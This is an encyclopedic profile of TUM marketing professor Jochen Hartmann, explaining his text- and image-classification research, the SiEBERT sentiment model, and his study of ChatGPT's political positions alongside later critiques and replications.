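# Jochen Hartmann: marketing scholar and researcher of machine learning at TU Munich

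## Career from Hamburg to Munich

Jochen Hartmann is a German marketing scholar who uses machine learning to analyse text and images. He has been Professor of Digital Marketing at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) since January 2023. Most of his papers deal with questions that matter to companies, such as what customers write about a product or which photographs make other people want to buy it.

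Outside marketing, people mostly cite Hartmann for *The Political Ideology of Conversational AI*, which he released with Jasper Schwenzow and Maximilian Witte in January 2023. It reported that the answers of ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had launched a few weeks earlier, favored left-libertarian and pro-environmental positions. The TUM School of Management lists it among his working papers. The paper is closer to his other work than its topic suggests, since Schwenzow and Witte have both also written about the analysis of videos and images with him and Mark Heitmann, the Hamburg marketing professor at whose chair he took his doctorate.

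Both sides of his work involve unstructured data (text, images, audio and video). An analyst can use sales figures directly, but must turn a customer's complaint or a chatbot's stated position on nuclear power into numbers or categories before starting any statistical analysis.

### Doctorate in Hamburg

Hartmann worked as a management consultant at McKinsey & Company before his doctorate, according to the TUM School of Management. He then joined Heitmann's Chair of Marketing & Customer Insight at the University of Hamburg.

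His dissertation, *Machine Learning Methods for Data-Driven Marketing*, consists of three essays. The University of Groningen's *Dr. Jochen Hartmann wins Wissenschaftspreis 2022* (2022) lists one as published in the *Journal of Marketing Research* and two in the *International Journal of Research in Marketing*. It also gives an estimate, without a source, that 80 to 95 percent of all data available to companies is unstructured. The figure is better read as "most" than as a measurement.

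The essays start from the problem that people post more comments and photographs online than human coders could ever sort by hand, so a company that wants to learn from them needs a program to do the sorting. BVM (2021), the professional association of German market and social researchers, described Hartmann's approach in its magazine. One essay, on pictures of branded products in social media, used more than 250,000 photographs. In the other two, he compared methods for sorting texts and examined what makes a method accurate and how much money a firm can lose by choosing the wrong one. Companies that cooperated with him provided several of the data sets.

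### The research unit on social media

Hartmann wrote the essay on branded photographs within research unit FOR 1452 of the German Research Foundation (DFG), Germany's main public funder of academic research. The unit ran from 2014 to 2022 under the title "Marketing of Hedonic Media Products in the Age of Digital Social Media". Hedonic media products are those people buy for pleasure, such as films, books, music and games.

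Social media had weakened companies' control over what the public heard about their products, and the unit's members set out to study the consequences. The DFG's *Marketing of Hedonic Media Products in the Age of Digital Social Media* divides the work into three areas, namely the structure of the networks, how individual consumers react to what happens in them, and how whole markets react to marketing there. A central project dealt with effects on society. One sub-project examined how online "firestorms", sudden waves of angry comments, affect the value of a brand. In the second funding period, the researchers extended the work from entertainment to other industries.

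The universities of Hamburg, Münster and Cologne took part, along with the Kühne Logistics University, which is also in Hamburg. Henrik Sattler, a marketing professor at the University of Hamburg, was the spokesperson. Mandler (2014) reported in *Effect of Social Media on Consumer Behavior and Marketing* that the DFG granted €1.5 million for the first three years. When the DFG extended the unit in 2018, Hamburg announced "a total funding of 4 million Euros", which could mean the sum for both periods or only the second.

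Hamburg also described the unit as the first that the DFG had ever funded exclusively in business administration, where such grants were rare. Kühne Logistics University's *Academic accolade for research project at Kuehne Logistics University* reports that three of the 189 groups then running were in that field. Both can be true if the other two groups mixed disciplines, but neither university explains the difference.

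Hartmann was still a doctoral student when the members met on 19 June 2018 to start the second funding period. Two doctoral students, Hartmann and Juliana Huppertz, presented projects that day, according to the University of Hamburg's *Kick-off for second funding period* (2018). Hartmann gave an overview of text mining methods (ways of extracting information from large collections of text) and an analysis of how consumers use brand images in social media. Huppertz talked about how a firm's messages drive demand in social networks. In hindsight, Hartmann's talk looks like an outline of his dissertation. The first half of the talk corresponds to the comparison of text classification methods he published in 2019 with Huppertz, Heitmann and Christina Schamp, and the second half to the 2021 paper on brand selfies.

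From 2019 to 2022 he coordinated the unit, while Sattler remained spokesperson and the senior professors ran the sub-projects. Heitmann's sub-project in the second period dealt with the visual presence of brands in social media. In *New Generation Marketing*, Meyer (2023) describes Hartmann as responsible for the "central project coordination". By June 2021, when he and his co-authors finished the manuscript of *The Power of Brand Selfies* (2021), he was a postdoctoral researcher at Hamburg. The paper lists the research unit as its source of funding.

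### Groningen and Munich

Hartmann became an assistant professor at the University of Groningen's Faculty of Economics and Business, in the Netherlands, in early 2022. In October 2022, the University of Hamburg's *Chair of Marketing & Customer Insight*, where he had previously worked, announced on its website that TUM had appointed him to its professorship of Digital Marketing. He moved to Munich in January 2023.

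TUM describes his rank in two ways. According to the School of Management's page *Prof. Dr. Jochen Hartmann*, he joined as "Assistant Professor of Digital Marketing". His entry in the university's central directory, also titled *Prof. Dr. Jochen Hartmann*, is headed "Professorship Digital Marketing". The Hamburg announcements refer to him as a professor without specifying his rank.

These descriptions probably do not conflict, because an assistant professor at TUM can hold a professorship in the German sense. For example, TUM's 2026 job advertisement *Tenure Track Assistant Professor in »Technology Management«* offers a six-year post at W2, the middle grade of the German pay scale for professors, with possible promotion to a permanent post at W3, the top grade. Hartmann's terms may differ, since the advertisement is for a different position. According to TUM's profiles, he holds the professorship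 of Digital Marketing and entered it as an assistant professor. They mention no later promotion.

In the summer term of 2026, TUM listed seven courses under his name. They include the general marketing lecture and seminars on generative AI in marketing, the role of the chief marketing officer "in an Age of AI", and data analysis for a racing challenge. He won the school's Best Teaching Award in 2024 for another of the seven, "Digital Marketing & Text Analytics". He also teaches machine learning at Mannheim Business School and the Vienna University of Economics and Business.

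Hartmann is also a regular visiting scholar at Columbia Business School in New York. His connection to Columbia began during his Hamburg years, when the DFG unit had international fellows from Columbia and he started publishing with Oded Netzer, a marketing professor at Columbia. With Netzer and Rachel Zalta, of the advertising company Taboola, he studied the supply of and demand for diversity in digital advertising, especially around the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020. Their early findings suggested that diversity in advertising pays off financially, according to the University of Hamburg's *Marketing researchers awarded prizes at European Marketing Academy Conference* (2021).

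In 2021 the market researchers' associations of Germany, Austria and Switzerland awarded Hartmann their prize for the best dissertation. Henning Schröder, who chaired the jury, singled out the unusual breadth and quality of the dissertation's data. A year later it also won the €10,000 science award of the EHI Retail Institute and GS1 Germany, two organisations close to the retail trade. Both juries were looking for research that companies could use, so the prizes are better evidence of the work's usefulness than of his academic standing. His best paper award for 2023 from the *International Journal of Research in Marketing* is a stronger sign of that standing, as is other researchers' use of his work. TUM's research portal lists 268 citations for "More than a Feeling", a 2023 article on sentiment analysis, which determines whether a text is positive or negative.

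### How a computer judges a review

Much of Hartmann's research depends on text classification, which means assigning each text to a category by computer. The categories can be whatever a researcher cares about. For the brand selfies paper, he and his co-authors needed to know whether a comment under a photograph expressed a wish to buy, as in "Now I want a Coke too!" The most common choice is simply between positive and negative. Take an invented review of a kettle:

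*I was worried this kettle would be cheap and noisy. It has never let me down.*

Any human reader can tell that the customer is happy, but a program needs a procedure to detect it. The three procedures that matter most for Hartmann's work operate very differently.

The oldest method uses a lexicon, a fixed list of words with assigned meanings or scores. The program looks up every word of the review in the list and adds up what it finds. Suppose the list gives "worried", "cheap" and "noisy" a score of −1 each and contains none of the review's other words. The total is −3, so the program classifies the review as negative. An analyst could add a rule that "never" reverses the score of the words after it, but this would not help here, because a list of single words has no entry for "let me down". The method's advantages are that it needs no training examples, it gives the same result every time,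 and anyone can see exactly which words produced the classification.

A second approach lets the program work out the word scores for itself. Someone first collects a few thousand reviews and labels each one as positive or negative, by hand or from the star ratings. The program, a classifier, turns each review into a list of word counts. It then adjusts a weight for every word until its verdicts agree with the labels as often as possible. In one standard version, logistic regression, the score of a new review is

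s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is the number of times a word occurs, each w is the weight of that word, and b is a starting value that reflects how common positive reviews are overall. The formula p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score into a probability that the review is positive.

With made-up but plausible weights, the classifier might score the kettle review as follows. The starting value is 0.5, since most reviews are friendly. "Worried" gets +0.6, because customers who mention a worry often go on to say that it was unfounded. "Cheap" gets only −0.3, as it can also be praise. "Noisy" gets −0.9, "never" +0.3, "down" −0.4, and the remaining words zero. The sum is −0.2, which gives a probability of about 45 percent that the review is positive. The classifier is still wrong, but by much less than the lexicon. Its weights reflect how people write about kettles, but it ignores word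 order. It would give the same words the same score in a random sequence, so it cannot connect "never" with "let me down". Counting short phrases as well as single words helps somewhat, if the phrases appear often enough in the labelled reviews.

The third method starts from a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on very large amounts of text that can generate and classify language. The network first learns to predict missing or following words, and each error leads to small changes in its internal numbers. To predict well, it has to capture how words affect one another. It therefore computes a new set of numbers for "down" each time from the surrounding text, instead of giving the word a fixed weight, and the numbers after "never let me" differ from those after "broke".

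Fine-tuning means further training an already trained model on examples of a particular task. Here, a researcher would add a final layer with two outputs, positive and negative, and train the network on labelled reviews until its outputs match the labels. These could be the same reviews that the classifier used, though fewer are often enough because the model does not have to learn English from them. The fine-tuned model would very probably classify the kettle review correctly, because the contrast between an earlier worry and later experience appears many times in its training data.

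However, the model's result can't be explained by pointing to a list of words. The model also needs more computing power, and one trained only on product reviews may do badly on sarcastic posts about politics. Sharing a good model lets others use it without training their own, and Hartmann has shared language models of his own. The TUM School of Management says they have been downloaded millions of times, though one user's software may download the same file repeatedly.

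The kettle is only one example, and it was invented to be difficult for word lists, so it cannot show which method is best. That requires testing the programs on many texts from more than one kind of source, which people have already labelled and the programs have not yet seen. Hartmann and his co-authors published such a test in 2019.

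## Measuring how well computers read text and images, 2018 to 2022

### Ten methods on 41 datasets

In *Comparing automated text classification methods* (2019), Hartmann, Huppertz and colleagues tested five lexicons and five machine learning methods on 41 sets of social media texts. The sets covered the major platforms and more than one language, and they varied greatly in size. They judged each method by how often it put a text in the same category as human readers had.

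At the time, most marketing researchers used one of two tools. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) is a general-purpose lexicon used to compute the share of a text's words in groups such as pronouns or positive emotions. A support vector machine is a classifier that, in its simplest form, gives each word a weight, as logistic regression does, but sets the weights to place the boundary between two categories as far as possible from the nearest training texts.

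Either random forest or naive Bayes performed best on every task, and support vector machines never did. All the lexicons, LIWC in particular, performed poorly compared with machine learning, and in some applications accuracy was barely above chance.

Naive Bayes compares how likely the words of a text are in each category. For the positive category it computes

P(positive) × P(w₁ | positive) × P(w₂ | positive) × … × P(wₙ | positive)

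where P(positive) is the share of positive texts in the training data, and P(w₁ | positive) is how often the text's first word occurs among all the words of the positive texts. It does the same for the negative category and picks the larger product. Suppose that half the training reviews are positive, that "refund" is ten times as frequent in negative reviews as in positive ones, and that "quickly" is twice as frequent in positive ones. If a review contains both words and the rest are neutral, the odds are 10 to 2, or 5 to 1, that it is negative. The method is naive because multiplying the probabilities treats the words as unrelated. "Credit" and "card" count as two pieces of evidence even though they usually come together.

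A random forest consists of decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it contains "good" and, if so, whether it also contains "not". Every branch ends in a category. A single tree tends to fit quirks of its training texts, so the program builds hundreds. It builds each tree from a random sample of the texts and considers only a random selection of words for each question. It then chooses the category that most trees predict. Since the trees make different mistakes, many of the mistakes cancel out.

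Naive Bayes did best with small samples, while random forest was consistently strong at sorting texts into positive, neutral and negative. The way the methods work may explain this. Naive Bayes only counts how often each word appears in each category, and a few hundred texts can be enough for that. A support vector machine sets all its weights together and may fit them to coincidences in a small sample. It also separates only two categories at a time, so it combines several decisions to sort texts into three. The decision trees in a random forest handle three categories as easily as two, and they can treat "good" differently when "not" is in the same text.

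Hartmann and Netzer (2023), in *Natural Language Processing in Marketing*, attribute part of the lexicons' weakness to context, since a word list that suits news articles may not suit social media. They warn that the resulting errors can lead researchers to wrong conclusions.

The University of Hamburg announced the paper on automated text classification methods in November 2018, and the *International Journal of Research in Marketing* printed it the following March. It was a finalist for the journal's best paper award for 2019. It has 344 citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature.

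### Brand selfies

The 2021 paper on brand selfies extended this kind of measurement from texts to photographs. Companies had been encouraging customers to post pictures of themselves with a product, and Coca-Cola had built a "Selfie Bottle" to help people photograph themselves while drinking. Hartmann and colleagues wanted to know whether such pictures make other people want the product.

They distinguished three types of picture. A consumer selfie shows a person's face and the product. A brand selfie shows only a hand holding the product, so viewers see it as if they were holding it themselves. A packshot shows the product alone.

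The data consisted of 43,585 pictures from Instagram and about 214,500 from Twitter, each showing the logo of one of 185 food and drink brands. The authors sorted 19,949 of the pictures by hand and used them to fine-tune VGG-16, an image network already trained to recognise objects on 1.2 million photographs. They also added mirror images to the training data because most people are right-handed.

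The network correctly classified about 91 percent of a further 600 pictures from each platform, 200 of each type, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. Heat maps of the areas that most influenced its classifications highlighted hands in brand selfies and faces in consumer selfies, which suggests that the network had learned the intended distinction. Packshots made up 64 percent of all the pictures, brand selfies 27 percent and consumer selfies 9 percent.

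Hartmann and his co-authors measured purchase interest by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a large language model from 2019, to recognise comments that express a wish to buy. One comment began "That burger looks good. I wonder where she got it?" The model estimated a 98.5 percent probability of purchase interest, although the comment contains no word for buying or wanting. Removing the word "got" lowered the probability by 49 percentage points. A lexicon of words like "want" and "hungry" would probably have missed the comment.

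Consumer selfies received 49 percent more likes than brand selfies on Twitter and 28 percent more on Instagram. But brand selfies drew more comments expressing a wish to buy, 78 percent more on Twitter and 70 percent more on Instagram. Packshots came in between. A company that chose its pictures by counting likes would therefore tend to choose ones that draw less interest in buying.

These percentages come from regression models that allow for differences in the logo's size and position, the caption, the sender's number of followers and other features. For likes on Twitter, the two kinds of selfie differed by 0.40 on the models' logarithmic scale, which means e^0.40 ≈ 1.49 times as many likes for consumer selfies.

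The language model was right 95 percent of the time on a test with equal numbers of purchase comments and other comments. But purchase comments appeared under only about 5 percent of posts, so even infrequent false alarms could make up a noticeable share of the comments it flagged. If false alarms were equally common under every type of picture, they would make the difference between the types look smaller than it is. They could create a difference only if they were more common under brand selfies.

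Selection is a bigger problem. People with devoted followers may post their own faces more often, and those followers may care more about the person than about the drink. More than 90 percent of the senders had only one picture in the data, so the authors could not compare different pictures by the same person.

Among 622 online ads for hand-held electronics, brand selfies had a click rate about 13 percent higher than consumer selfies, though neither differed significantly from packshots. Hartmann and his coauthors also randomly assigned 750 people to see one of three versions of an invented Instagram post about a burger. Average purchase interest on a seven-point scale was 5.21 for the brand selfie, 4.81 for the consumer selfie and 4.65 for the packshot. Willingness to like the post did not differ significantly between versions, perhaps because the sender was a stranger.

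In a second experiment, with 450 people and an aloe vera drink, the brand selfie again scored higher than the consumer selfie, 3.99 to 3.47, but did not differ significantly from the packshot. The advantage of brand selfies over consumer selfies is therefore better supported than their advantage over plain product pictures. None of the data show whether anyone bought anything.

The authors attribute this to self-reference, meaning that viewers relate the product to their own experience, which is easier when they see it from the holder's point of view. In the burger experiment, people who saw the brand selfie reported more such thoughts. Once the analysis accounted for these thoughts, the type of picture made no further significant difference. But participants rated their purchase interest before their self-reference, so those who already wanted the burger may simply have reported more thoughts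 about eating it.

Hartmann's other 2021 paper on visual data, *Understanding videos at scale* (Schwenzow, Hartmann and colleagues), explains how business researchers can use automated techniques to analyse videos. It addresses the problem that analysing videos by hand is slow, while the automated techniques are scattered across technical publications.

### Language models overtake the 2019 winners

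Hartmann had already moved on from random forest and naive Bayes by the brand selfies paper, which used RoBERTa. *More than a Feeling*, which he wrote with Heitmann, Schamp and Christian Siebert, made the systematic case for that move. It appeared online in 2022 and in print in March 2023. The article is a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many earlier ones, and covers 272 datasets with 12 million labelled texts.

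Fine-tuned language models performed best. On average, their accuracy was more than 20 percentage points higher than that of established lexicons. Krugmann and Hartmann (2024) report in *Sentiment Analysis in the Age of Generative AI* that these models outperformed older machine learning methods by about 10 points.

The 2019 comparison may still be right about the methods it tested, but it included no fine-tuned language model. Google researchers released BERT, the best known of the early ones, in October 2018, shortly before the comparison appeared. The ten methods it tested all relied on a word list or on what they could learn from the labelled texts at hand. A language model also uses what it learned about English in earlier training, including how the surrounding words change a word's meaning, as with "down" in the kettle review.

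*More than a Feeling* also found that language models can do worse in practice than on leaderboards, which are public rankings based on a few standard datasets. Accuracy depends most on the number of categories and the length of the texts, but also on where the texts come from. According to figures Krugmann and Hartmann took from the meta-analysis, a fine-tuned RoBERTa correctly classified 97 percent of Yelp reviews but only about 85 percent of one set of political tweets.

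### SiEBERT and the other released models

Few marketing researchers train language models themselves, so the group also released a ready-to-use model, SiEBERT. Hartmann announced it in May 2021, well before the article came out, and reported more than 2,000 downloads in less than a month (*New Release*, 2021). SiEBERT is a version of RoBERTa that he and his co-authors fine-tuned on 15 datasets of English reviews, tweets and other texts, and it takes two lines of code to run. *You Shall Know a Tool by the Traces it Leaves* (2024), a study of sentiment tools, lists the sources of the training data, including the 2019 comparison.

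SiEBERT can only classify text as "positive" or "negative", so it has to put even a factual sentence such as "The parcel came on Tuesday" into one of the two categories. *You Shall Know a Tool by the Traces it Leaves* points out that averaging the results for several sentences can still produce a value in the middle.

The model card, the description published with SiEBERT, gives an average accuracy of 93.2 percent, against 78.1 percent for a common alternative. Hartmann wrote that the group had fine-tuned and evaluated the model on the same 15 datasets, and he contrasted it with models trained on a single type of text, such as movie reviews. The comparison favors SiEBERT because, even if the group kept the test texts out of the training, it had been trained on other texts from the same sources. The 15-point gap is therefore good evidence for training on varied texts, but it does not measure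 how well the model handles an unfamiliar source.

Krugmann and Hartmann later tested SiEBERT on 16 datasets. It averaged 95.8 percent and got every text right in two sets of Amazon reviews, one on DVDs and one on electronics, where other fine-tuned models reached at most 93 percent. Perfect scores are suspicious in a task where human readers sometimes disagree, and the most likely reason is that SiEBERT had seen some of the same reviews in training. Krugmann and Hartmann say that its training on many review datasets probably explains its high performance.

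They also included one dataset that they knew was not in SiEBERT's training data, Amazon headphone reviews from 2022. SiEBERT classified 93 percent of them correctly. This is the best available evidence that the model works on new texts, but it comes from only about 200 reviews, so the margin of error is roughly 3.5 percentage points either way. Product reviews are also the kind of text SiEBERT was trained on most.

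Researchers have nevertheless used SiEBERT on very different material. *Automated item evaluation* (2026), a study on predicting which test items reviewers will reject, used it to measure the tone of critiques that another language model had written. The study used SiEBERT because it generalises across types of text. The difference between its internal scores for "positive" and "negative" served as a continuous scale, which partly makes up for the lack of a neutral category.

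Hartmann has released at least two other text models, which he and Netzer list alongside SiEBERT. One, from the brand selfies project, adds a neutral category. Hartmann and his co-authors trained it on 5,304 hand-labelled posts, and it correctly classified 86.1 percent of 1,327 others. The other, which he developed with Netzer and a co-author named Zhang, assigns texts to basic emotions such as anger and joy. They trained it on 19,677 texts from six datasets.

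All of these models predate the spread of chat models, which can classify a review from a plain-English instruction without labelled examples. Krugmann and Hartmann have since tested three chat models on the same task.

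## Testing ChatGPT's political positions, 2022 to 2023

In *The political ideology of conversational AI* (2023), Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte reported three experiments from December 2022 in which they typed political statements into ChatGPT and recorded whether it agreed. They had registered their plans for all three beforehand, which limited their freedom to choose a convenient analysis afterwards.

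The paper lists the three authors as equal contributors. Jasper Schwenzow and Maximilian Witte were at Hamburg Business School, part of the University of Hamburg. Schwenzow was the lead author of the 2021 paper on video analysis. Witte finished his master's degree in December 2021 and joined Heitmann's chair as a research assistant and doctoral student a month later, according to the University of Hamburg's *Maximilian Witte*. He and Hartmann have continued to publish together, and the University of Hamburg lists a 2026 article they wrote on classifying marketing images.

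Witte and Schwenzow, two of the three marketing researchers who wrote the ChatGPT study, had already written a working paper in 2022 with Heitmann and two others on decision aids based on natural language processing, which help people choose by working with ordinary language. The ChatGPT study cites that paper where it discusses people asking the chatbot for political advice.

### The three questionnaires

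A voting advice application is a website that compares a user's answers to policy statements with the positions of political parties. Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education has offered one, the Wahl-O-Mat, since 2002, and people used it more than 21 million times before the 2021 federal election. The 2021 edition had 38 statements, such as "Air traffic should be taxed higher." The parties supply their own positions, and users answer "agree", "neutral" or "disagree".

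The Wahl-O-Mat then calculates an alignment score for each party, the percentage agreement between the party's answers and the user's. A statement earns a full point if the two answers match, half a point if only one is neutral, and nothing if they are opposed. Someone who answered "neutral" throughout would therefore score at least 50 percent with every party.

For the Netherlands, Hartmann and his co-authors used the StemWijzer, an older application with 30 statements in its 2021 edition. They also used the political compass test, a 62-statement questionnaire that places answers on an economic left-right axis and a social libertarian-authoritarian axis. The test offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option.

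The prompts told ChatGPT to choose one of the permitted answers. It often added a justification anyway, and its replies to the German and Dutch statements averaged 81 words.

The abstract mentions 630 political statements, but only 130 of them are distinct. The authors ran the 38 German statements and the 62 compass statements six times each and the 30 Dutch statements once, which gives 228 + 372 + 30 = 630. To test how stable the answers were, they followed the main run with an identical repeat, a run in reverse order, one with politer wording, one with every statement negated and one in Spanish.

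### What ChatGPT answered

In the main German run, ChatGPT agreed with 20 statements, disagreed with 5 and was neutral on 13. It scored 72.4 percent with the Greens, 67.1 percent with the socialist party Die Linke and 64.5 percent with the Social Democrats (SPD). The pro-business FDP and the conservative CDU/CSU each reached 55.3 percent, and the nationalist AfD 38.2 percent.

ChatGPT's answers favored tighter limits on rent increases and a faster rise in the carbon price. But unlike the Greens, ChatGPT opposed a general speed limit on motorways, supported keeping the constitutional limit on government debt, and agreed that only the politically persecuted should receive asylum.

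In the Netherlands, the highest score was 47 percent, for the green party GroenLinks, followed by 40 percent each for the Socialists and the Social Democrats. These scores are much lower than the German ones, mostly because the Dutch scores count only identical answers. ChatGPT was neutral on 11 of the 30 statements, and GroenLinks on one of those. With half points, as in Germany, GroenLinks would have scored about 63 percent.

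All six runs of the political compass test placed ChatGPT in the left-libertarian quadrant. For example, ChatGPT agreed that possessing marijuana for personal use should not be a crime and disagreed that the rich pay too much tax.

### "Left-leaning" is firmer than "Green"

The six German runs gave these alignment scores, in percent:

| Party | Main run | Identical repeat | Reversed order | Politer wording | Negated | Spanish |
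|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 72.4 | 65.8 | 71.1 | 78.9 | 75.0 | 71.1 |
| Die Linke | 67.1 | 63.2 | 71.1 | 73.7 | 75.0 | 71.1 |
| SPD | 64.5 | 57.9 | 60.5 | 65.8 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| FDP | 55.3 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 47.4 | 51.3 |
| CDU/CSU | 55.3 | 56.6 | 51.3 | 48.7 | 47.4 | 56.6 |
| AfD | 38.2 | 44.7 | 36.8 | 31.6 | 38.2 | 39.5 |

Merely repeating the main run lowered the Greens' score by 6.6 percentage points, the equivalent of two and a half statements. Their lead over Die Linke in the main run was only two statements, so chance alone could have produced it. The two parties also tied in three of the six runs. (The paper's text counts two ties and overlooks the Spanish one.)

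The leftward lean is more stable. In every run, all three left-leaning parties scored higher than the other three, and the AfD came last. But the gap between the SPD and the CDU/CSU shrank to half a statement when the identical test was repeated.

Another possible explanation is that ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever statement it was given. Going by the party positions printed in the paper, someone who agreed with all 38 statements would score 63 percent with the Greens and 50 percent with the AfD. The run with negated statements is evidence against this explanation. Someone who agreed with every negated statement would have scored only about 37 percent with the Greens, but ChatGPT scored 75 percent.

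### Turning agreement into votes

The paper also compares ChatGPT with German voters, and this is its weakest part. To get from alignment scores to something like vote shares, the authors divided each party's score by the sum of all six:

share of party i = Aᵢ / (A₁ + A₂ + … + A₆)

The six party scores in the main run add up to 352.8, so the Greens' score of 72.4 gives them a share of 20.5 percent. Die Linke's share is 19.0 percent. Hartmann and his co-authors then subtracted each party's share of the 2021 vote, rescaled so that the six parties add up to 100 percent. They reported that the shares based on ChatGPT's answers were higher than the vote shares by 13.7 percentage points for Die Linke, 4.3 for the Greens and 3.1 for the FDP.

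The formula biases every party's share towards one sixth of the vote. Someone who agreed equally with all six parties would give each 16.7 percent, and would appear to strongly prefer whichever party was smallest. The last column below shows the excess such a person would produce.

| Party | Converted share | Rescaled election result | Reported excess | Excess with equal agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
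| Die Linke | 19.0% | 5.3% | 13.7 points | about 11 points |
| Greens | 20.5% | 16.2% | 4.3 points | about 0.5 points |
| FDP | 15.7% | 12.6% | 3.1 points | about 4 points |

The election results in the table are calculated from the reported differences and are consistent with the official results. The Greens won 14.8 percent of all votes, Die Linke won 4.9 percent, and the six parties together won about 91 percent.

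Most of Die Linke's 13.7 points therefore reflect its small size. The FDP's excess is smaller than it would be if ChatGPT agreed equally with every party, so it is not evidence that ChatGPT favored the FDP. The distortion is reversed for the SPD, which won 25.7 percent of the vote, or about 28 percent after rescaling, but has a converted share of only 18.3 percent. By this measure, ChatGPT was about 10 points less favorable to the SPD than the voters were. Yet the SPD had the third-highest alignment score, and the alignment scores are better evidence than the comparison with vote shares.

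### The objection to forced choices

In 2024, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, by Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, made a more basic criticism of the whole line of research that Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte's paper had helped to start. It found 12 studies that had given the political compass test to language models, of which theirs was the earliest. Ten of the 12 used prompts that pushed the model to pick one of the four answers.

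Röttger and his co-authors tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without pressing them to choose an answer. Three gave no valid answer to any of the 62 statements, and the fourth gave one. In a sample of invalid answers from all ten models in the study, 95 percent included a statement that the model could not express an opinion. They argued that a side taken only under pressure is poor evidence of a model's political position.

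They also showed how much the wording matters. When they asked the question in ten near-identical ways, such as replacing "opinion" with "view", GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 statements. On axes where negative numbers mean left and libertarian, its position ranged from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). Those two points are further apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump were on the same test in 2020. When they asked for free text, such as a blog post, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements and never the other way round.

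Hartmann and his co-authors had at least varied their prompts, which most of the other studies had not. But Röttger and colleagues pointed out that Hartmann's team ran each variant only once, and that ChatGPT scored much closer to the centre on the negated version of the compass test.

The objection is weaker against the German and Dutch experiments. The voting advice applications allow a neutral answer, which ChatGPT chose for about a third of the statements, so the prompt did not always force it to take sides. GPT-3.5 also stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under all ten wordings. The criticism casts less doubt on the direction of the lean than on any exact position on a chart or claim about how ChatGPT would have voted.

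*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) accepts that many of the questionnaire studies have poor methods, but argues that the lean must be real because so many of them agree. This argument is only partly convincing, since studies that share a method can share its errors. Agreement from a different kind of test would be stronger evidence.

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, combined 3,916 writing requests from real chatbot conversations, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues. They gave a large sample of these prompts to eight models available in late 2024 and classified whether each resulting text was for or against the issue. The models expressed a consistent stance on most issues even in response to neutral prompts, which included no request for an opinion. GPT-4o-mini wrote most favorably about social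 justice and environmental policy.

Data on American voters were available for 20 of the issues. On 17 of them, all the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. On a scale from −1 (all against) to 1 (all in favor), the models were on average about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. The voter data come from volunteers on a website, and the 20 issues may not represent American politics as a whole. But the result is the strongest support for the general finding of 2023 because it doesn't depend on forced choices.

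### Newer models and other questionnaires

Later models have produced similar results on the Wahl-O-Mat. In *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025), Dormuth, Franke and colleagues ran the 2025 edition five times each on GPT-4o and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Averaged over the three models, the Greens scored 79 percent, the SPD 77, Die Linke 76, the CDU/CSU 47 and the AfD 28. The statements had changed since 2021 and the models could give some of them double weight, so the higher scores do not show that the lean has grown. The researchers also had to tell DeepSeek V3 to "assume the role of a voter" before it would take sides, which is what Röttger objected to.

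Kurtulus and Kruspe (2025), in *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, put each statement of the same edition to three models 100 times. The AfD ranked last in agreement with all three, including Grok-3-mini from xAI, whose leadership had said it wanted a less "woke" model. GPT-3.5, the older model in the comparison, matched the Greens' positions on 84 percent of the statements in German but only 58 percent in English, and its scores for the other parties fell too. Since only identical answers counted, more neutral answers in English could explain the drop.

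The size of the measured lean depends on the questionnaire. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) compared the political compass test with questions from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades. They tested 11 models with 30 versions of each statement, some rewritten to express the opposite view. A model that agreed with both a statement and its opposite did not count as biased. GPT-3.5 leaned left on both questionnaires, but the compass test exaggerated how far. GPT-4 was close to the centre.

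Hartmann and colleagues suggested that the lean might come from the web text used for training, the people who wrote and ranked sample answers, or OpenAI's content filters, but they left the question open. Faulborn and colleagues found that models trained only to predict text were near the centre, while versions of the same models further trained to follow instructions were clearly to the left. This suggests that the lean comes from the later training rather than the web text, at least for the open models they could compare.

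The "pro-environmental" half of the 2023 result also holds, more mildly, for many newer models. In *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues gave 31 models questions from a regular German survey on environmental awareness. Nineteen scored above the average German both in concern about the environment and in how they assessed environmental problems, and four scored below it in both. But 22 of the 31 were within one standard deviation of the human average, so most would not stand out among German respondents. Most models put the economic cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide at between 50 and 200 euros, below the German environment agency's estimate of 300 euros.

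These are default answers, and a user's own context can change them. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues had seven open models take the political compass test while playing invented personas. When they added right-wing authoritarian cues to the personas, every model's answers moved in that direction.

The most serious challenge to the questionnaires is Barmettler's *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026). It first tested 66 models on Smartvote, the Swiss voting advice application, and found the familiar lean to the left. Barmettler then gave nine leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the official summaries of 48 national referendums and asked them to vote yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost every time when asked in German, so the main results cover the other eight. On Smartvote, the models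 agreed with the Social Democrats on average 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte, but in the referendums they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more.

Barmettler suggests that models endorse progressive principles but are more cautious about specific laws. That fits two of the models, Grok and Mistral, which voted no on 94 and 83 percent of the referendums, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative. However, Smartvote also includes specific proposals, such as a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, so it doesn't test only principles.

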